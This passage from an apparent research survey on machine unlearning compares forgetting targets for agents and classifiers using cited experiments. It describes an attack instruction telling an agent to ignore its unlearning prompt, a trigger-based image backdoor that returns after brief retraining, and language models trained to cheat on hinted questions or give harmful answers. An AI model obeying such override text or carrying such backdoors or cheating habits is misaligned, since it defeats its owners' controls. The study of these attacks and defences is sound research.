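In *Secure Forgetting* (2026), Ye, Zhu and colleagues came closest to comparing the levels directly by making the same language-model agents forget states, trajectories and whole environments. They assume that the agent's owner can query the underlying model but can't change its weights. The agent stores what it has learned in a memory file of past states, actions and rewards, which is included in the model's prompt.

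### Three definitions in one agent

The levels differ in what the agent may do afterwards:

- To forget a state, the agent must lose its memory of that state and never enter it again.
- To forget a trajectory, it must lose its memory of the sequence. It may still visit each of the states, but not in the recorded order.
- To forget an environment, it must lose every memory of the place and earn less reward there, as if it had never seen it.

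Taken literally, the formula for trajectories is stricter than this description, because it bans each step individually by setting the probability of every recorded move to zero. If the forgotten route is A, B, C, D, the agent can still go from A to B and then turn off under the description, but under the formula it can't even move from A to B.

The owner also adds an instruction to the prompt, because after its memories are deleted the agent could return to the same place and learn about it again. A smaller language model, the conversion model, writes three candidate instructions for each request. The agent tries them, and training makes the conversion model more likely to write the kind that worked. For a household agent that had to forget one cabinet, the instruction was to remove "cabinet 6" from the list of places to look. The instruction names what the agent should forget, which is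 a privacy problem. In one of the paper's examples, a driving agent has learned where private homes are, and an instruction of this kind would keep the location in the prompt.

In GridWorld, an agent collects treasures from a grid with obstacles. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, the average number of steps per task changed as follows:

| Forget target | Before | After, same grid | After, other grids |
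|---|---|---|---|
| A state | 20.1 | 22.4 | 20.2 |
| A trajectory | 19.9 | 22.5 | 20.0 |
| The environment | 20.5 | 57.4 | 20.6 |

These step counts don't rank the levels, because extra steps mean different things at different levels. When the agent forgets a state or a trajectory, the two or three extra steps are an unwanted detour. When it forgets an environment, the extra steps are the goal, and the paper counts any increase as success. The size of the request also matters. Forgetting ten states raised the count to 28.8, while forgetting three trajectories raised it only to 23.1.

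Tasks that the agent was not meant to forget allow a fairer comparison, because success on them means the same thing at every level. The next table shows GPT-4o-mini's success rate on such tasks in ALFWorld, the simulated household, before and after forgetting. Here, a state is an object such as a cabinet, and an environment is a kind of room, such as one with a bed.

| Forget target | One target | Two targets |
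|---|---|---|
| Object | 95% → 93% | 97% → 94% |
| Trajectory | 91% → 88% | 91% → 88% |
| Category of task | 85% → 83% | 85% → 70% |
| Environment | 94% → 93% | 93% → 84% |

The level hardly matters when there is one target, but broad targets do much more damage when there are two. Ye and colleagues think this happens because the model applies the instructions too broadly. Llama 3.3 lost 13 points after forgetting two environments but only 3 after forgetting two categories of task, while Claude 3 Haiku never lost more than 4 points with two targets. This is some evidence that broad targets have larger side effects, at least when the method is a prompt, but the effect depends on the model.

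A broad unlearning target can affect tasks it was not meant to cover. GPT-4o-mini had to forget tasks that involve heating, but it also refused to put things into a microwave when the task didn't require heating them. When the instructions were written as computer code, its success on the remaining tasks fell from 88% to 71%. Claude 3 Haiku made the opposite mistake and carried out a task to put a "hot" mug in a cabinet, apparently without inferring that it would have to heat the mug first. A test for the action "heats an object" would have allowed the microwave task and blocked the mug task.

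Ye and colleagues also built a reference agent whose instructions had never mentioned the target. On tasks whose best route ran through the forgotten cell, the original agent entered that cell 99% of the time, the unlearned agent 2% and the reference agent 1%. The 1% figure suggests that leaving a cell out of the instructions works like removing it from the map, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learner retrained without data on a cell might well walk through it if it lay on the shortest route. In an environment-level test, an observer could reconstruct 96% of the grid from the original agent's behaviour, 18% from the unlearned agent's and 15% from the reference agent's. The environment inference test in *Reinforcement Unlearning* lacked this comparison with a reference agent.

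The paper also includes a theorem that bounds how far the unlearned agent's behaviour can differ from the reference agent's. The proof assumes that the best instruction already makes the two agents behave almost identically. The theorem therefore limits how much worse the trained instructions can be than the best ones, but does not show that the best ones produce forgetting.

### Can a prompt make an agent forget?

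In *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, Shi and Wang object that an agent with unchanged weights can still reproduce the forgotten behaviour. They tested this by putting forget trajectories into the prompt of their own ALFWorld agent. They then added an attack, a further instruction to ignore the unlearning prompt. These are the results for the cleaning tasks:

| | Original agent | One trajectory in the prompt | One trajectory, with attack | Fifty trajectories in the prompt |
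|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact repetition | 33.9% | 29.4% | 31.2% | 16.2% |
| Task success | 91.5% | 92.2% | 91.7% | 81.2% |

The prompt with a single trajectory barely worked, so the attack had little to undo. Shi and Wang conclude that forgetting works even less well with many trajectories in one prompt, but in their own figures exact repetition fell by half. The agent's general competence did get worse, with success in tasks that involve cooling an object dropping from 83.7% to 62.5%.

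It is debatable how much this counts against *Secure Forgetting*. No public code existed, so Shi and Wang wrote their own version and adapted it to work with specific sequences of actions rather than general rules such as searching the farthest places first. They seem to have left out the conversion model, since they call the method training-free and use fixed templates. When Ye and colleagues removed that model, GPT-4o-mini's success at forgetting ALFWorld objects fell from 100% to 84%. The agent in the new test was also a small model trained heavily on these tasks, so it may follow new instructions less well.

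The objection doesn't really depend on the experiment, though, because the weights are unchanged by design and anyone who can remove the prompt gets the old agent back. An owner who can't change the weights has no better option, but should call the result a restriction.

Deleting memory entries has a similar weakness, because later entries may depend on the deleted ones. *Forgetting Without Restarting* defines a precise reference for comparison, a twin agent that received the same inputs without the unwanted item. The two agents are identical until the item arrives, so a developer can start from the state saved just before that point and rerun only the rest. The twin has the same weights as the original, so this reference covers only what the agent picked up during the session.

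### What each level requires and what it leaves

The table below covers the methods that change an agent's weights or value estimates. Its entries on side effects and leftover behaviour combine measurements with reasoning, because no experiment has compared all four levels in the same trained policy.

| | Environment | Trajectory | State or observation variable | Step property |
|---|---|---|---|---|
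| What the developer must specify | An environment that the agent can tell apart from others by its inputs | A list of recorded sequences | Particular states and actions, or one input | A test that works on any step |
| Access needed | The environment or labelled samples from it, plus states from other environments | The forgotten and retained recordings; language-model agents also need to attempt the tasks again | The value estimates and recorded trajectories | A place to act, usually a simulator, where the unwanted behaviour still occurs |
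| Innocent behaviour affected | Everything the agent does there, and often in similar environments | Useful steps in the forgotten sequence and in others like it | Other uses of the same state or input | Actions that lead up to a violation, and behaviour near the limit |
| Behaviour left over | The same habit in every other environment | The same habit learned from other recordings, or reached by a slightly different route | The same habit in neighbouring states; information that other inputs also reveal | Violations within the permitted cost, and in situations that training never reached |
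| Computation | About a tenth of retraining in grid worlds | About 1.5% of retraining for TrajDeleter; exact methods need large stores of totals | Several passes over the recordings, so far only with small tables | Further reinforcement learning; no measured comparison with retraining |
| Retraining reference | Exists, but may perform just as well in the "forgotten" place | Exists, and is clearest for fixed datasets | Exists for an input; doubtful for a single state inside a trajectory | None in the strict sense |

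Internal features don't have a column because a feature is a place to make an edit. The request behind the edit is still about something else, such as a robot that acts as if it were holding an object.

*Forgetting by Rewriting* (Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) divides deletion methods into exact ones, certified ones, which come within a stated statistical distance of retraining, and heuristic ones, which offer no guarantee. By this standard, the bandit learner that subtracts a record from its averages and the learner that keeps noisy totals for online episodes are both exact. TrajDeleter, GiRPO and the methods for whole environments are heuristic.

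The paper's own exact method works on image classifiers whose weights come from formulas instead of gradual training. The data enter these formulas only through sums, so the developer can subtract a deleted image's contribution and solve the equations again. A deletion can also reverse some choices, such as the label the model gives to an unlabelled picture, so the method calculates how far any score can move and rechecks only the choices that were close. The results matched retraining in all 2,400 requests, up to rounding error. However, the method sacrifices accuracy. The version that can remove an image's influence from every weight classified only 49% of the images correctly in a standard ten-class test. As with the running totals for trajectories, exactness depends on a model simple enough to rebuild from sums.

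Exact deletion can also reveal who asked for it. An attacker with both the old and the new model could pick out the deleted records with an AUC of 0.89 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### A reference for a property that names no data

None of the three labels fits a step property such as "speed is above the limit", because the request does not specify any data to delete. A developer with a fixed dataset could try to create a reference by removing every step above the limit and retraining on the rest. But without examples of speeding, the retrained agent would not necessarily learn to avoid it. It would speed if its value estimates were too high at speeds it had never seen. Also, for the benchmark robots that exceed the limit in more than 90% of their steps, hardly any data would remain.

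The nearest usable reference is an agent trained under the constraint from the start. It probably broke the constraint many times while learning, so it is not equivalent to an agent that never saw the behaviour. It can still serve as a benchmark for violations and reward, but not for whether the repair kept the habits it should have.

Comparing an unlearned agent with only one constrained agent would be unreliable, because two training runs can produce different policies. Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) use a better procedure for image classifiers in *Erased, but Not Gone*. They retrain ten models without the forgotten class, measure how much these differ from one another, and check whether the unlearned model falls outside that range. They use an eleventh retrained model to check the procedure. The same could be done with ten constrained drivers, comparing violations per thousand steps and reward.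 An unlearned driver inside the range would pass this behavioural test, but that would not show that any data had been removed from its weights.

### Close neighbours of the forget set

A narrow target avoids labelling harmless behaviour as unwanted, but it leaves wanted and unwanted behaviour close together. *Machine Unlearning Under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in image and text classifiers, dividing the retain set into adjacent examples, which resemble the forgotten ones, and remote examples.

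In one experiment, a classifier sorts pictures into 20 broad groups and has to stop recognising aquarium fish as fish. The other four kinds of fish are adjacent, and the remaining 95 kinds of picture are remote. These are accuracies on the training images:

| | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 99.99% | 100% | 100% |
| DELETE, an existing method | 0% | 3.57% | 98.37% |
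| Cheng and colleagues' method | 0% | 98.17% | 98.44% |

DELETE has in effect forgotten all fish. The other fish make up only four of the 99 retained kinds, so the average accuracy over the whole retain set would still be about 94.5%, which might satisfy an evaluator. The same model would have been a success if the request had been to forget every fish.

Cheng and colleagues first raise the error on the forget set while a Lagrange multiplier holds the error on remote examples steady, much as one can hold a robot's cost near its limit. They then repair the adjacent examples, removing from each update whatever would change the average error on the forgotten or remote ones. However, the model can relearn some forgotten examples while the average stays the same. Suppose four forgotten pictures each have an error of 4. After the repair, the errors might be 0, 0, 8 and 8, which still average 4,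 but the model recognises two of the pictures again. The method therefore also sorts the errors from before and after the repair, compares them in order and penalises the differences. Without this penalty, accuracy on the forgotten training images climbed back to 18.87%.

The method did less well where the groups overlapped more. In a test on face photographs, accuracy on new adjacent images fell from 89.93% to 75.05%, and the model still correctly classified 25.48% of new images of the forgotten kind. In all these results, forgetting also means only that performance dropped, not that the model matches a retrained one.

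No one has run this experiment on a trained policy, but the lesson seems to carry over. When the target is an environment, the adjacent cases are similar environments, such as the near-copy that lost 61% as much reward as the forgotten grid. When the target is speeding, the adjacent cases are the steps immediately before and after each burst, when the car is just under the limit, while parking is a remote case. I therefore expect a finer target to move over-unlearning to the boundary rather than eliminate it. A developer can at least look for it there by reporting behaviour just below the limit separately from the rest.

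### Behaviour that is hidden, and behaviour that is gone

An agent could pass all these tests and still retain what it was supposed to forget. In Yong and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, a method called SCRUB reduced accuracy on the forgotten class to 0% and kept it at 98.98% on the other classes. But the network's internal response to the forgotten images had a similarity of only 0.517 to that of retrained models, which had a similarity of about 0.8 to one another.

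They also trained the models on five forgotten images to see how fast they would relearn the class. Seven of the ten reference models reached 90% accuracy on the class, after 44 to 48 passes through the data. Models unlearned with a method called SSD needed 25 to 35 passes, and those unlearned with POUR-D needed 15 or 16 in two of three runs, so these models had kept something that made relearning easier. A model unlearned with a fourth method, Amnesiac, did not relearn the class in the time allowed, although its internal activity was also far from that of the reference models, so an unusual internal state does not prove that the old ability will return.

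Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that no test of a model's outputs can establish whether it has forgotten. For any model that seems to have forgotten, one can build another that gives the same output for every input, but whose hidden layer also contains all the features of the model before unlearning, connected to the output with weights of zero. Any score based on outputs is the same for both. The simplest real case is a classifier whose output for one class has been deleted. It can never predict that class again, but its hidden layers are unchanged.

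The construction is for classifiers, but it would also work for a policy network, with actions as the outputs. It applies equally to a count of individual speeding steps and to a total reward. A finer check measures the agent's behavior more precisely without revealing any more about what its weights contain. If the request was only to stop speeding, this limit may not matter until someone trains the agent further.

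Their experiment with a backdoor shows why it can matter, and why retraining is sometimes the wrong standard. An attacker stamped 1% of the training images with a trigger that makes an image classifier give a label of the attacker's choice. The defender knew about only a tenth of these images. Retraining without that tenth left the attack working 76% to 100% of the time, because the classifier still learned the trigger from the rest. Editing a single layer lowered the success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%. But when the edited layer was the last one, one training step on 120 clean images and 8 poisoned ones brought the rate back to between 76% and 100%, while a clean model given the same step stayed at 1% to 2%.

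Suppose a developer has found ten recordings of a speeding car, but not all of them. Exact deletion of those ten would satisfy the strict definition of unlearning, but the car would still speed because of the remaining recordings. A test on every step can target the behaviour regardless of which recordings taught it, which is the strongest practical argument for working at the level of steps. This argument doesn't establish whether the behaviour would later return.

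### What makes suppression last

The best evidence on this comes from language models. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave, suppressed the behaviour in several ways, and then tried to bring it back. One group of models cheated on multiple-choice questions whenever the prompt hinted at a wrong answer. Another gave harmful answers to many kinds of questions after training on insecure code.

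PEARL is a variant of GRPO. The model answers from the beginning in some attempts. In others, it continues a recorded bad answer that has been cut off at a random point, and it is rewarded for recovering. The update uses only the part the model adds. The table gives the misbehaviour rate of a 20-billion-parameter model. "Retrained" means after further training on the data that had caused the problem, with 2,000 examples for cheating and 18,000 for harmful answers.

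| | Cheating, suppressed | Cheating, retrained | Harmful answers, suppressed | Harmful answers, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on good answers | 5.9% | 35.5% | 3.8% | 14.8% |
| GRPO | 6.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 21.8% | 1.0% | under 2% |

Harmless training can also weaken suppression. After 6,000 examples of unrelated reasoning, cheating rose from 5.9% to 11.1% in the model trained on good answers, and from 2.0% to 4.1% with PEARL. In a smaller model with 4 billion parameters, though, plain training on good answers resisted 2,000 new examples of cheating better than PEARL did, probably because those answers dealt directly with the hints.

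PEARL gives one reward to the whole continuation, so its labels are no finer than GRPO's. It differs from GRPO in where training starts. In one comparison, He and colleagues gave GRPO the same number of attempts per prompt, and PEARL still had a lower rate of harmful answers. In these experiments, then, durability came from practising recovery in more situations rather than from finer labels.

For a car, the equivalent would be to start some simulated episodes at 70 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, or halfway through a burst of acceleration. A policy that has stopped speeding rarely visits such states, so ordinary training gives it little practice in slowing down from them. A penalty at every step would suit these starts well, because it would reward braking as soon as it began. The benefit would come from combining the starts with the penalty, which none of the studies of step penalties described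 so far has tested.

Those studies also don't measure how quickly a repaired agent relearns the old habit. In a simple test, a developer would remove the penalty, train the repaired agent on reward alone, and count the updates until it speeds as often as it did before the repair. Any capable driving agent will probably start speeding under those conditions, even one that learned under the limit from the start. If the repaired agent reaches that rate much sooner than a group of agents that learned under the limit from the start, the habit was still in its weights.
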